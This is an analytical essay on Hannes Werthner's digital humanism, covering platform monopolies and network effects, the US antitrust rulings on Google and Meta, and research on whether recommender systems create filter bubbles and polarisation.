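# Hannes Werthner on platform power, tech monopolies and the case for regulation

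## Hannes Werthner and the Vienna Manifesto

Hannes Werthner is an Austrian computer scientist and a retired professor of e-commerce at TU Wien, the Vienna University of Technology. In 2019 he initiated the Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism, a statement of principles on technology and society that more than 1,000 people have since signed. Digital humanism is an approach to describing, analysing and trying to influence how technology and people affect each other, with human rights as its standard. The Digital Humanism Initiative, the international group around the manifesto, is based at TU Wien. It runs lectures and publishes statements.

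Werthner argues that the Web began as an open network but is now controlled by a few companies, that their recommender systems steer what people see and do, and that regulators must intervene. A recommender system is software that predicts what a user will respond to and selects or ranks content accordingly, for example by choosing which video to play next or which hotel to list first. The companies he has in mind are platforms, whose main asset is the network of users and suppliers they connect, and the data about them. A hotel-booking site, for example, doesn't need to own hotels, but it does need both hotels and travellers to use it.

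### From punch cards to Tiscover

Werthner began his studies in 1973–74, when students still used punch cards to enter their programs into a mainframe. In an interview with Sophie Wiesinger, in *TU Wien Should Have a Philosophy Department*, he recalls dropping the box of cards that held his master's thesis and spending a whole day repairing the damage. He first really used the Internet in the 1980s, as a postdoctoral researcher in Milan, to e-mail friends and colleagues.

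Werthner told Theresa Aichinger-Fankhauser in *Where did we go?* that he started out in mathematics, statistics and simulation and came to the Web through tourism. In 2000 he founded the E-Commerce Competence Center with universities and Austrian companies, and in 2006 he became professor of e-commerce at TU Wien. The Wilson Center's short biography, *Hannes Werthner*, lists him as dean of the faculty from 2016 to 2019 and names recommender systems among his research fields. The bibliography dblp includes a 2006 journal special issue on recommender systems that he introduced with Francesco Ricci, later a co-author of the manifesto. Werthner therefore helped to study and promote the technology he criticises when he writes about software that ranks and selects.

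He also built a platform, Tiscover, which grew out of an information system for the Austrian province of Tyrol and went online in 1995. Holidaymakers could use it to read about the province and book a stay. Tirol Werbung, the provincial tourist board, counts it among the world's first tourism platforms on the Internet. The idea was not obvious at the time. In *A digital humanism view on e-tourism* (2022), Werthner recalls the first ENTER conference on information technology and tourism, held in Innsbruck in 1994, where one speaker described electronic markets and another foresaw digital agents acting as copies of ourselves. The audience's response, he writes, was "This is absolute nonsense."

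By 2006 Tiscover had more than 2,000 tourist boards and similar bodies as customers. HRS, a company from Cologne, took it over in 2008. Werthner said in an interview with the media theorist Gunther Reisinger (2024), in *Digital Humanism*, that Tiscover "was then sold and disappeared".

Werthner cites figures from HOTREC, the European association of hotels and restaurants, showing that Booking.com had 71.2% of the business that went through online travel agents, while regional systems like Tiscover accounted for 1 to 2% of bookings. Booking.com's lead is partly explained by the network effect, which makes a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. A booking site becomes more useful to travellers as hotels join, and more useful to hotels as travellers use it. When this leaves one or a few firms with nearly the whole market, the outcome is called "winner takes all".

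Looking back on e-commerce from Austria, Werthner described himself to Reisinger as "an observer of missed opportunities". He said many European projects failed because local, regional and national interests conflicted, and he did not blame American companies. In his article on tourism, he makes much the same complaint about hotels, which each look after themselves and hardly coordinate within their region. He also told Aichinger-Fankhauser that his faculty had a plan for human-centred AI that needed one million euros a year, but could not find the money.

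So Werthner criticises platforms as someone who built one early and saw others take the market. That gives him first-hand knowledge of how such markets work, but it could also give him a grievance. A sceptic could reasonably ask whether Tiscover lost to an emerging monopoly or to a service that travellers liked better.

### The workshop of April 2019

The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and Nathalie Weidenfeld had already used the name "digital humanism" as the title of a 2018 book on ethics in the age of artificial intelligence. Werthner told Reisinger that he was setting up an international advisory board around the same time, and that the computer scientists involved were repeatedly uneasy about how much their field was changing the world outside it. They wondered whether they bore some responsibility for those changes, and soon concluded that they could not answer that question alone.

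The result was a two-day workshop in Vienna in April 2019, with over 100 participants from universities, government, industry and civil society. Lawyers, anthropologists, philosophers and historians of technology spoke alongside computer scientists. Werthner explains that the organisers chose the word "humanism" for its link to the Enlightenment and the idea that people are responsible for their own thinking. They also had a local model in the Vienna Circle, a group of early twentieth-century philosophers and scientists who sought to base philosophy on logic and experience.

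The participants discussed and adopted the manifesto at the workshop, and the published text, TU Wien's *Vienna Manifesto on Digital Humanism* (2019), is dated May. The Kreisky Forum's event page, *digital humanism*, credits Werthner with initiating it. He is listed first among its 32 authors, who include Edward Lee of Berkeley, Moshe Vardi of Rice University and Helga Nowotny, a former president of the European Research Council. The wording is therefore a compromise among many people, unlike that of his own essays.

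Hans Akkermans, a professor of business informatics in Amsterdam, suggested that the text be a manifesto. Werthner told Reisinger that it was meant as an "outcry", aimed at decision-makers but also at computer scientists, since they take part in those decisions too.

The Vienna Manifesto opens with a quotation from Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the Web, "The system is failing." He was a good person to quote in an outcry that computer scientists address partly to themselves, because nobody can dismiss him as an outsider who dislikes technology. Werthner has dated the remark to 2018, but it comes from a 2017 Guardian interview, *Tim Berners-Lee on the future of the web*. Berners-Lee was also criticizing something narrower than the manifesto suggests. As Digital Journal reported at the time, he went on to talk about advertising revenue and clickbait, which in his view did nothing to promote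 truth and democracy.

The Vienna Manifesto adds a longer list of worries to the quotation: the monopolisation of the Web, extremism on social media, the loss of privacy, digital surveillance, and "filter bubbles and echo chambers". An echo chamber is a setting in which people meet mostly views like their own. A filter bubble is an echo chamber created by algorithmic selection rather than by the user's own choice of company. The manifesto lists the two together, but they call for different remedies, since a regulator can change an algorithm more easily than it can change whom people choose to associate with.

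### The eleven principles

After the diagnosis come eleven principles, in this order:

1. Digital technologies should promote democracy and inclusion.
2. Privacy and freedom of speech are essential to democracy and belong at the centre of the signatories' work.
3. Rules and laws, based on broad public debate, must secure accuracy, fairness, accountability and transparency in software.
4. Regulators need to intervene with tech monopolies, which concentrate market power and stifle innovation.
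5. Humans must go on making the decisions that can affect human rights; automated systems may support them but not replace them.
6. Computer science must work together with the social sciences, the humanities and other disciplines.
7. Universities produce new knowledge and critical thought, and so carry a special responsibility.
8. Researchers in universities and industry must engage openly with wider society.
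9. Practitioners share responsibility for the effects of information technology and need to understand that no technology is neutral.
10. New curricula should combine the humanities, the social sciences and engineering.
11. Teaching about informatics and its effects on society must start as early as possible.

The Vienna Manifesto has only three sentences on monopolies. More than half of its principles concern science, teaching and professional conduct, as one would expect from a gathering at a university. Werthner has since given platform power more prominence. In his 2022 article, he puts it first in his list of the Web's failings and restates the demand on regulators in stronger words.

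When the manifesto appeared, the European Union had none of the three laws that now shape the argument over platforms. The Digital Services Act (DSA) governs how online services handle content, recommendation and risks to society. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) sets rules of conduct in advance for the largest platforms, the "gatekeepers" on which businesses depend to reach their customers. The AI Act regulates AI systems by level of risk and sets duties for the makers of general-purpose models. In 2022 Werthner counted the DSA, the DMA and the proposed AI Act as signs that public awareness was growing.

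### Why he thinks the outcome is open

All of these demands rest on a premise that Werthner put to Wiesinger: "There is no technological or economic determinism," and therefore "we can decide" how technology develops. He says economic interests drive most of the development, but the public is told that it happened automatically. He would like policymakers to see through this and fears that they do not.

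His evidence comes partly from people who were there. At a celebration of the Internet's fiftieth anniversary at the Royal Society in London, the computer scientist Alan Kay said that many other paths had been possible, some of them friendlier to users. Vint Cerf, who co-designed the Internet's basic protocols, said that he and his colleagues should have set up a board with political scientists, sociologists and psychologists. They had not realized that they were building the infrastructure of a whole society. Werthner also cites *Power and Progress*, a history of technology by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, which argues that computers could have done more to help workers and less to replace them.

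He gave Reisinger a more technical example. An engineer can design a system to be efficient or to survive faults, and the two goals conflict. The designers of the Internet wanted it to survive faults, so they chose to make it decentralised and somewhat less efficient, though the technology did not require them to.

This is good evidence that other designs were available, but weaker evidence that another design would have lasted once companies began to compete on top of it. Tiscover, for example, was a regional alternative that vanished. Werthner expects markets to become still more concentrated. That forecast fits his premise only if concentration is what happens when nobody intervenes, and he does seem to mean it that way. He told Reisinger that unless Austria's big institutions learn to cooperate in networks, "Google & Co will eventually decide what the Internet looks like". This matters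 because, if network effects produced the same few winners under any set of rules, regulators could improve how the winners behave but could do little about their power.

### The movement and his writings

Werthner admitted to Reisinger that "we are mostly preaching to the choir", and the list of authors supports his point, since none of the 32 gives a company as an affiliation. In June 2026 four Viennese universities announced the Center for Digital Humanism Vienna, with the computer scientist Peter Knees as designated director and a start planned for the fall, according to WU Vienna's *Center for Digital Humanism Vienna founded* (2026). TU Wien Informatics' *Digital Humanism* describes the centre as still "taking shape". News.at's *Orientierung in turbulenter Zeit* (2026) reports that the ten-year plan foresees 15 to 20 staff and that the centre is to raise its research money, about one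 million euros a year at first, through grants and commissions.

Werthner's own case is spread over several short texts:

- An essay of 2022 on digital sovereignty, in the collection *Perspectives on Digital Humanism*. He argues there that Europe should aim for "strategic autonomy", the capacity to choose key sectors and set one's own rules in them.
- The article on tourism, from October 2022, which he labels an opinion piece and not a scientific paper in the strict sense.
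- A chapter of 2024 in the textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism*, on how the Web changed and what the movement proposes to do about it.
- A book of 2025. The German edition came out with the Viennese publisher Picus in February, as TU Wien's *New Books on Digital Humanism* announced, and the English one, at 117 pages, with Springer in June, according to the bookseller's page Thalia's *Digital Humanism On Digitalization and Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

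Werthner repeats the same arguments across his texts, as he acknowledges in the tourism article, so a claim that appears in all of them counts as one claim. According to its table of contents, his German book, *Digitaler Humanismus*, has a chapter on platforms, with a part on platforms and AI, and another on the failing system. Regulation comes near the end, in a chapter whose title translates as "It is simple, it is complicated".

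## Why platforms concentrate, and what harm it does

Werthner's account of the Web starts with the American counterculture. The people who used the early newsgroups and bulletin boards wanted to share information freely, with nobody in charge. Moshe Vardi, who co-wrote the manifesto, argued in his 2018 essay *How the Hippies Destroyed the Internet* that this ideal led to its own failure, and Werthner agrees. Readers wouldn't pay for what they read, so advertisers did. Websites adopted the business model of newspapers and added personalisation, since a company that records what visitors click on can charge more for showing them advertisements. Companies then had a reason to rank content by the clicks it would bring.

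Werthner likens the outcome to the "tragedy of the commons", in which people ruin a shared resource because nobody limits its use. The comparison is loose, because readers don't wear out a web page the way too many animals wear out a pasture. The outcome looks more like enclosure, in which companies fence off something that was open to all. Enclosure better fits one of his own examples, Wikipedia, which volunteers write and which, by an estimate he cites, accounts for nearly half the value of all Google searches.

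### How a lead turns into a lock

Advertising favours large search engines, because more visitors give them more to sell and more data to target ads. Network effects add to this advantage. The Weizenbaum-Institut, a Berlin research institute, points out that Google's search business brings together users, website operators and advertisers, and that each group attracts the others. Costs also fall with every additional user while revenue rises. The institute concludes that the platform economy is practically predestined to produce monopolies. Werthner describes the same mechanism, but he rejects determinism, so he would have to object to the word "predestined".

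A better service can lose to one with more users. To illustrate with numbers that are not Werthner's, suppose a messaging service is worth its quality in points, plus one point for every ten million people a user can reach on it. The established service has a quality of 5 and 90 million users, so it is worth 14 points. A newcomer with a quality of 8 and 10 million users is worth 9.

| | Established service | Newcomer |
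|---|---|---|
| Quality | 5 | 8 |
| Network, if the services are separate | 9 | 1 |
| **Total, separate** | **14** | **9** |
| Network, if the services are connected | 10 | 10 |
| **Total, connected** | **15** | **18** |

With separate networks, users stay with the worse service. All 100 million would be better off, at 18 points each, if they moved together, but nobody gains by going first. The newcomer needs more than 35 million users before the next person has a reason to switch. If the two services must be interoperable, users of one can message users of the other, as with e-mail. Everyone can then reach all 100 million people from either service, and the newcomer wins because it is the better service.

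On the same numbers, a newcomer whose quality is above 13 would beat the leader even with its 10 million users, without any help from a regulator. People can also keep two apps on their phones, which lowers the barrier further. So network effects protect a leader against rivals that are somewhat better, but much less against rivals that are far better or offer something new.

Werthner's evidence for concentration is mostly about market value. He notes that seven of the world's ten most valuable companies were platforms in October 2020, compared with two in 2013. Cristiano Codagnone, in slides that TU Wien hosts, puts the seven largest platforms at 69% of the platform economy's total value of six trillion euros. These figures reflect what investors expect the companies to earn and don't measure how much of any particular market a company controls, which a competition court has to establish.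 Werthner adds, however, that some platforms do hold 50 to 90% of their markets, as in search.

### Services that nobody can do without

Werthner says that the large platforms' services have become public goods, meaning that people and companies have to take part because they would otherwise be shut out of public life. "Utility" would be a better word, since economists use "public good" for things like street lighting, from which nobody can be excluded. Annabelle Gawer of the University of Surrey described platforms in similar terms in *Digital Power* (2025), a TU Wien DIGHUM lecture that Werthner moderated. In its full title, platforms are described as "new social institutions" and the dominant organisational form of the digital age. In a heading in his German book, Werthner poses as a question whether they are that dominant form.

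Werthner writes that the companies know more about citizens than states do, provide services of a quality that states cannot match, and use every loophole to avoid taxes. His best example is the Covid apps that European governments wanted in the spring of 2020 to warn people who had been near someone infected. Phones would exchange codes over Bluetooth, and then either a central server or each phone would work out who had been close to whom. France and the United Kingdom wanted the central server. Apple and Google, whose operating systems run nearly all smartphones, built the Bluetooth functions for matching on the phones. Germany switched to this design in April and the United Kingdom in June. France kept its server, and Apple refused to lift the limits that hampered the French app on iPhones.

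Werthner says that Apple and Google, rather than the countries, decided the architecture and functions of these apps. That is slightly too strong, since France chose a different design, though with drawbacks. The case is also awkward for digital humanists, because many privacy researchers preferred the companies' design, which kept records of people's contacts off government servers. But even if the decision was good, two companies overruled elected governments on a public-health tool, and voters in those countries had no way to hold the companies to account.

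The economic harm Werthner describes is harder to attribute to platforms. He observes that income inequality has risen in nearly all major advanced economies since the 1980s, and that the gap between leading companies and the rest has widened too. He admits that the causes are hard to isolate, and he also blames deregulation. Platforms may have made inequality worse, but they did not start its rise, since Google was founded only in 1998 and Facebook in 2004.

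### The case for leaving them large

Werthner concedes that platforms make markets more efficient by lowering transaction costs, the costs of finding someone to deal with, agreeing on terms and making sure both sides keep to them. An opponent can use this to argue that if travellers gain from seeing every hotel in one place, one large booking site serves them better than five small ones. In the example above, dividing all 100 million people equally between two separate copies of the established service would leave each person with 10 points, where most had 14.

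He also cites a study by the management scholar Michael Cusumano, which compared 43 large listed platform companies with 100 large firms in the same businesses over 20 years. The platforms needed half as many employees relative to their sales and made about double the profit. The smaller staff is a sign of efficiency, but the higher profit may also reflect weak competition, because competitors would normally force a company to pass much of such a saving on to its customers.

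Most users pay no money for the platforms. Allison Stanger, a political scientist at Middlebury College, made this point at an online event where Werthner also spoke. TechTarget's *Digital humanism aims to balance human needs, emerging tech* quotes her as saying that "there's no monopoly pricing here" and that consumers get things for free, though she added that users give up their personal data in exchange. Competition authorities have long looked for harm in higher prices, and here they find none on the user's side.

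Codagnone explains free services as a pricing strategy. A platform lets one group join for free to build the network, and charges another group that wants to reach them. For example, people search for free while businesses pay for advertisements. Lisa Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, argues that Google's hold on advertising software raises the prices of ordinary goods and services, so consumers pay after all. That is plausible, since companies have to recover what they spend on advertising, but it is hard to say how much this adds to shop prices.

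Facebook users make a more direct argument in a lawsuit that they asked an appeals court to revive. They claim that the company's monopoly allowed it to take their data without compensation, according to MediaPost's *Meta Users Press Appeals Court To Reinstate Monopoly Claims* (2026). They have to show that a competing network would have paid them, which is difficult because the large existing rivals don't pay for data either.

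The last opposing argument is that leading companies lose their position, and Werthner's own examples support it. He lists nine companies that changed the business landscape, among them Google, eBay, Skype, Facebook and Airbnb, and notes that all were newcomers. Each had to overtake an established company. Microsoft, which had bought Skype, shut it down in 2025. However, the youngest company on his list, Instagram, was founded in 2010 and bought by Facebook two years later, as Google had bought YouTube in 2006. A leader that can buy its challengers is less likely to be displaced by them. Werthner expects new services to keep appearing and the market to become more concentrated anyway.

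### Harm that has no price

In *Big Tech, Concentration of Power, and New Approaches to Antitrust*, a talk at a digital humanism summit, Viktoria Robertson (2023), a competition lawyer at WU Vienna, offers a different reply to the point about free services. She accepts that the present worry is not a direct threat to prices or innovation, but proposes that competition law also consider "democracy-related harm", meaning damage to things like free elections, a free press and free speech. Her examples include political advertisements aimed at narrow groups of voters, app stores that bar pro-democracy apps, and news that a platform ranks by expected advertising revenue.

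There are precedents for using competition law to protect democracy. Robertson finds democratic aims in American antitrust law and in the German ordoliberal school, whose members wanted competition law to keep private power in check. EU merger law already allows a member state to depart from the usual rules to protect the plurality of its media, and Austria has special provisions for media mergers. She asks whether such provisions could extend to social media.

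But much of Robertson's list doesn't depend on size. A small network can also aim advertisements at voters or spread false news. If a court divided Facebook into two companies with the same business model, both would probably do what Facebook did. The idea works best where size itself causes the harm. For example, one app store can bar an app from millions of phones, and a merger can give one company two large collections of personal data. Robertson says that lawyers must respect the limits of competition law, and she leaves open whether it is even a good starting point.

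### Google and Meta in court

Werthner has cited the American antitrust suits against Google and Facebook as signs of growing public awareness. The courts have since ruled on them.

In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Google had paid Apple and others to make it the default search engine on their devices, which deprived rivals of the queries they needed to improve. A year later he banned exclusive deals and ordered Google to share some search data, but he let it keep its Chrome browser and continue paying for default placement. Both sides have appealed. Google argues that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws", according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). The states that sued alongside the Justice Department want the payments banned. They argue in a brief, quoted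 in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, that Google can otherwise "buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct". The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

The second Google case concerned ad tech, the software that sells advertising space on websites. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema in Virginia ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in ad tech. Google had tied its ad exchange, which auctions the space, to the ad server that websites use to manage it. The Justice Department and 17 states asked her to make Google sell both, but on 2 September 2026 she refused. *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026) reports that she thought a break-up too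 complex, saw no committed buyer and expected interoperability and data sharing to achieve the same result. The European Commission, however, considers a sale the only remedy for the same conduct, according to *A US court says Google keeps its ad exchange* (Constantin, 2026).

For six years, Google must let rival exchanges work with its ad server in the same way as its own exchange, and share real-time data with them. The plaintiffs had asked for fifteen years. If the order survives, it will test the numerical example's assumption that connection is enough for a better rival to grow. Montoya, a critic of the ruling, has doubts because the plaintiffs had evidence that Google invented a new way to favour itself whenever it dropped an old one. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that Google is appealing. Law360's *DOJ Touts 'Substantial' Ad Tech Fix, Leaves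 Room For Appeal* reports that the Justice Department praised the remedies in September but left room for its own appeal over the break-up.

In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta, Facebook's parent company, against the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. He ruled that the FTC had to prove that Meta holds a monopoly now, whatever it held in the past, and had failed to do so because Meta competes with TikTok and YouTube. The FTC has appealed and still defends a narrower market of "personal social networking services", according to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026). Meta responds that posts by friends make up less than 15% of Facebook's feed and 5% of Instagram's, as MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reports.

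That figure partly weakens and partly supports Werthner's argument. If people mostly see content from strangers, their friends do less to keep them on Facebook, and the network effect explains less of Meta's position. But software must then be selecting nearly all of what they see.

The results differed mainly because judges in the Google cases could examine contracts and tie-ins in markets whose boundaries had stayed fairly stable, while the FTC had to define a market that changed during its case. The Google rulings support Werthner on concentration but complicate his explanation of it. If network effects had been enough to keep Google on top, it would hardly have needed to pay for default placement. Some of its dominance came from conduct that a court can forbid, which is consistent with his belief that the outcome is open.

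He has less to be pleased about on remedies. According to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*, US agencies have tried three times to break up a large technology company and failed each time. Trials against Amazon and Apple are still to come.

### AI in the same hands

Both Google judges gave weight to the possibility that AI might disrupt the market without a break-up. Montoya thinks the opposite has already happened in search. Werthner's view of AI also gives reason to doubt the judges. He argues that only the large platform companies and the start-ups linked to them can compete in AI, because they control the computing power and the data, and that universities are less and less able to keep up. He also calls ChatGPT a kind of privatisation, because a company trained it on what the public had written.

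The start-ups are important to that claim because they both compete with the older companies and depend on them. OpenAI and Anthropic are newcomers, like the companies on his list of platforms, but OpenAI has relied on Microsoft for money and computing power, and Anthropic on Amazon and Google.

Open-weight models are the best evidence against Werthner's argument. Their developers publish the finished model, so anyone with suitable hardware can download and run it. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) calculates the lag using benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A company has little power to dictate terms to its customers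 if others can download an equally good model a few months later.

Werthner's argument is stronger on who controls the means of building AI than on who can use it. Downloading an existing model doesn't provide the computing power needed to train the next one. Two of the largest platforms are also involved in the alternatives, since Ergo comes from Amazon and Alibaba is an investor in Moonshot AI, the company that makes Kimi. Companies that publish their models can also stop publishing them.

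Concentration among chatbots has a partly different cause. A person gains little from others using the same chatbot, so network effects are weaker than on a booking site or a social network. The main barrier is the cost of training, which a company must pay before it has any users. Making chatbots interoperable would do little to lower that barrier, but access to computing power would help much more.

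## Recommender systems and echo chambers

Besides the platforms' market power, Werthner objects to how their recommender systems work. He writes in his textbook chapter that what people see, get and do on the Web "is defined by the distance measure of a recommender's similarity matrix", even though they seem to have absolute freedom. A similarity matrix is a table of numbers showing how alike users are, and the distance measure is the formula that produces those numbers.

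### Three readers and four articles

Suppose a news site has three readers and four articles. A 1 means that the reader has clicked on the article.

| | Weather report | News story on a road toll | Angry column on the toll | Concert review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Clara | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A common formula is cosine similarity, which treats each row as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows. With only ones and zeros, it equals the number of articles that both people have read, divided by the square root of the product of their totals. Anna and Ben share two articles and have read two and three, so their similarity is 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82. The full matrix looks like this:

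| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Ben | 0.82 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Clara | 0.50 | 0.41 | 1 |

The site now ranks the two articles that Anna hasn't read. Ben read the column and Clara read the review, so the software weights each article by its reader's similarity to Anna. The column scores 0.82/(0.82 + 0.50) = 0.62 and the review scores 0.38. The column goes to the top of Anna's page, although no editor picked it for her and she didn't ask for it.

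If Anna clicks on it, her row becomes identical to Ben's. Her similarity to Ben rises to 1, and her similarity to Clara falls to 0.41. The next time Ben and Clara each read something new, Ben's article will score 0.71 for Anna and Clara's 0.29, compared with 0.62 and 0.38 before the click. Anna may have clicked only because the column was at the top.

Ranking by expected clicks can lead to the same mistake about a whole audience. Say that the column and the review are equally appealing, and that 10% of readers click on whichever comes first and 4% on whichever comes second. If the site shows the column first to 1,000 people, it records 100 clicks on the column and 40 on the review. Software that measures interest by those counts will rate the column two and a half times as popular and keep it on top. Engineers can avoid this loop by correcting for position or showing some articles at random,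 though the site gets fewer clicks while it shows random articles. The preface to the textbook *Introduction to Digital Humanism* (Werthner, Ghezzi and colleagues, 2024) alludes to this loop when it describes recommenders as working from people's "perceived or induced preferences".

Still, "defined" is too strong a word. The formula determines how clicks count, but readers supply the clicks, and with different clicks the same formula would have put the review first. Large platforms also tend to use neural networks that combine many signals, so a single matrix is a simplification.

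### From clicks to a "delusion"

Sites funded by advertising rank content to get clicks, and Werthner writes that negative emotions generate more clicks. Users adapt to the recommendations and follow them. He concludes that people are under a "delusion" about both their individual freedom and what they have in common. Eichinger, Knees and Werthner's *Digitalisierung und wir*, the German school edition of the textbook, similarly describes a loss of individual and collective autonomy that people often don't notice.

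The example illustrates the point about freedom, since Anna probably thinks she chose the column herself. The point about what people have in common applies to lists of the most-read articles. Such a list adds up the clicks of people who each saw a different page, so it is not a simple record of what the public cares about. Werthner therefore calls the common view a "summary" of views that software had already individualised.

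Only Anna sees the page that the recommender system selects for her. Newspaper readers didn't have a free choice either, because an editor chose the front page, but they knew that everyone else had the same one, and they could blame the editor for it.

### Designing for variety

Peter Knees, who is to direct the new Viennese centre, wrote the textbook's chapter on recommenders with Julia Neidhardt and Irina Nalis. They trace part of the problem to the way developers test their systems. A developer hides some of the ratings that users gave in the past and checks how well the software predicts them, so software that offers people more of the same does well. The chapter proposes further measures of quality:

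- **Diversity:** how wide a range of items the user gets.
- **Novelty:** how many of the items are new to the user.
- **Serendipity:** whether some items are both unexpected and welcome.
- **Coverage:** how much of the whole catalogue the system is able to recommend.

The news site could build diversity into its ranking by subtracting 0.3 from any article on a topic that Anna has already read about. The column would fall to 0.32 and the review, at 0.38, would come first. If the site subtracted only 0.2, the column would stay on top. The ranking therefore depends on the number chosen, and a company that earns money from clicks has a reason to choose a low one. Eichinger and colleagues argue that in areas such as news and job advertisements, society's values should come before the provider's aims, and that policy and regulation can ensure this.

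Fairness is harder to quantify because more people have a stake in it. On a job site, applicants want to see good vacancies whatever their sex or origin, and small employers want the site to show their vacancies too. Knees and his co-authors accept that no system can satisfy every idea of fairness at once.

They are also more careful about filter bubbles than the manifesto is. They distinguish a technological filter bubble, in which one user's recommendations become less varied over time, from a societal one, in which the public splits into groups with sharply different opinions. They report that studies of how recommenders affect the variety of what people consume have been inconclusive. Software could also narrow what people see without changing what they think, so evidence of a technological bubble is not necessarily evidence of a societal one.

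### Do people sort themselves?

Werthner's opponents say that people seek out others who agree with them, online as well as offline, and that algorithms add little. The best data on what people see come from Facebook in 2020. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, analysed the feeds of all adult users in the United States. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups on their own political side and 14.7% from the other side. Only 20.6% of users got more than three quarters of their content from their own side, but Facebook had 231 million monthly American users, so that was nearly 48 million people. Politics and news each made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

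These figures combine the effects of users' choice of friends and Facebook's ranking, and researchers disagree about how much the ranking contributes. In a companion study, Sandra González-Bailón and colleagues concluded that the algorithm increased political segregation in the news people saw. *Are algorithmic bias claims supported?*, a 2023 letter in *Science*, responded that the evidence did not show an overall increase for the users and months studied.

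A simulation can separate the two causes more clearly. For *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) built a social network of 500 simulated users, each run by a language model with a biography drawn from an American election survey. The users could post, repost and follow one another. On average, about 92% of follows were within the same political camp.

In the basic version, half of each user's ten-post feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, and the software favoured popular posts, so the two researchers are not quite right to say that this happened without a recommendation algorithm. The version that showed those posts in chronological order is a better test. Political sorting remained as strong there, but attention spread more evenly. The Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 when everyone has equally many and 1 when one user has them all, fell from 0.83 to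 0.51. Even a feed that favoured empathetic and reasoned posts reduced same-camp follows only to about 87%.

Larooij and Törnberg's simulation supports Werthner's opponents on echo chambers, but the language models that simulate partisans may caricature them. The researchers warn of such bias and call their results a starting point.

Data from X, formerly Twitter, also count against the filter bubble. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, compared what the same people saw in X's algorithmic feed and in its chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts, newest first. Among the political posts that Democrats saw, 9.3% were conservative in the algorithmic feed and 5.4% in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed therefore showed them a larger share of posts from the other side than they got from the accounts they had chosen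 to follow, although it also favoured activists from their own side.

Yet the same comparison supports Werthner's broader claim that software steers what people see, and an algorithm can do this to a large degree without surrounding them with like-minded people. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged 13,212 likes, against 2,781 in the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also showed posts by news organisations 58% less often and posts by political activists 27% more often.

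### Changing the feed

Researchers have altered people's feeds to test whether any of this changes opinions. Academics did this with Meta during the 2020 US election, and Meta could not block publication. Nyhan and colleagues ranked posts from like-minded sources lower for half of 23,377 consenting Facebook users over three months. The share of such posts fell to 36.2%, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share of posts from the other side rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%, because much of the replacement content came from neutral sources.

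None of the eight main measures of attitude, which included hostility to the other party and belief in false claims, changed detectably. The researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. Users also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw. These results are strong evidence against the idea that an echo chamber on Facebook keeps people polarised from month to month. They are weaker evidence about how users became polarised, since most had used Facebook for years before the experiment began.

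*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023) reports an experiment in which Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms, which supports Werthner's view that companies rank content to hold attention. But the users also saw more political content and more untrustworthy content, and their political attitudes did not change detectably.

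Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later disputed the result on untrustworthy content in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's algorithm during the experiment, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. The control group therefore had an unusually cautious algorithm. In separate data, untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% during the period of the changes.

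Guess and colleagues found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If the emergency changes cut such content by 24% throughout the study, the ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 22% less than the chronological feed. This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and studied different periods. The dispute also affects the finding on attitudes, since a comparison with Facebook's normal algorithm might have produced a different result.

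Courthouse News reports that Michael Wagner, the study's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much. Meta said it had been open about the changes.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran an experiment without X's cooperation, which Science published in 2025. 1,256 American users of X installed a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. The extension moved these posts down for some users and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds.

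Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers equate each change with about three years of the long-term trend in the United States. Both effects are uncertain, and the first could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees.

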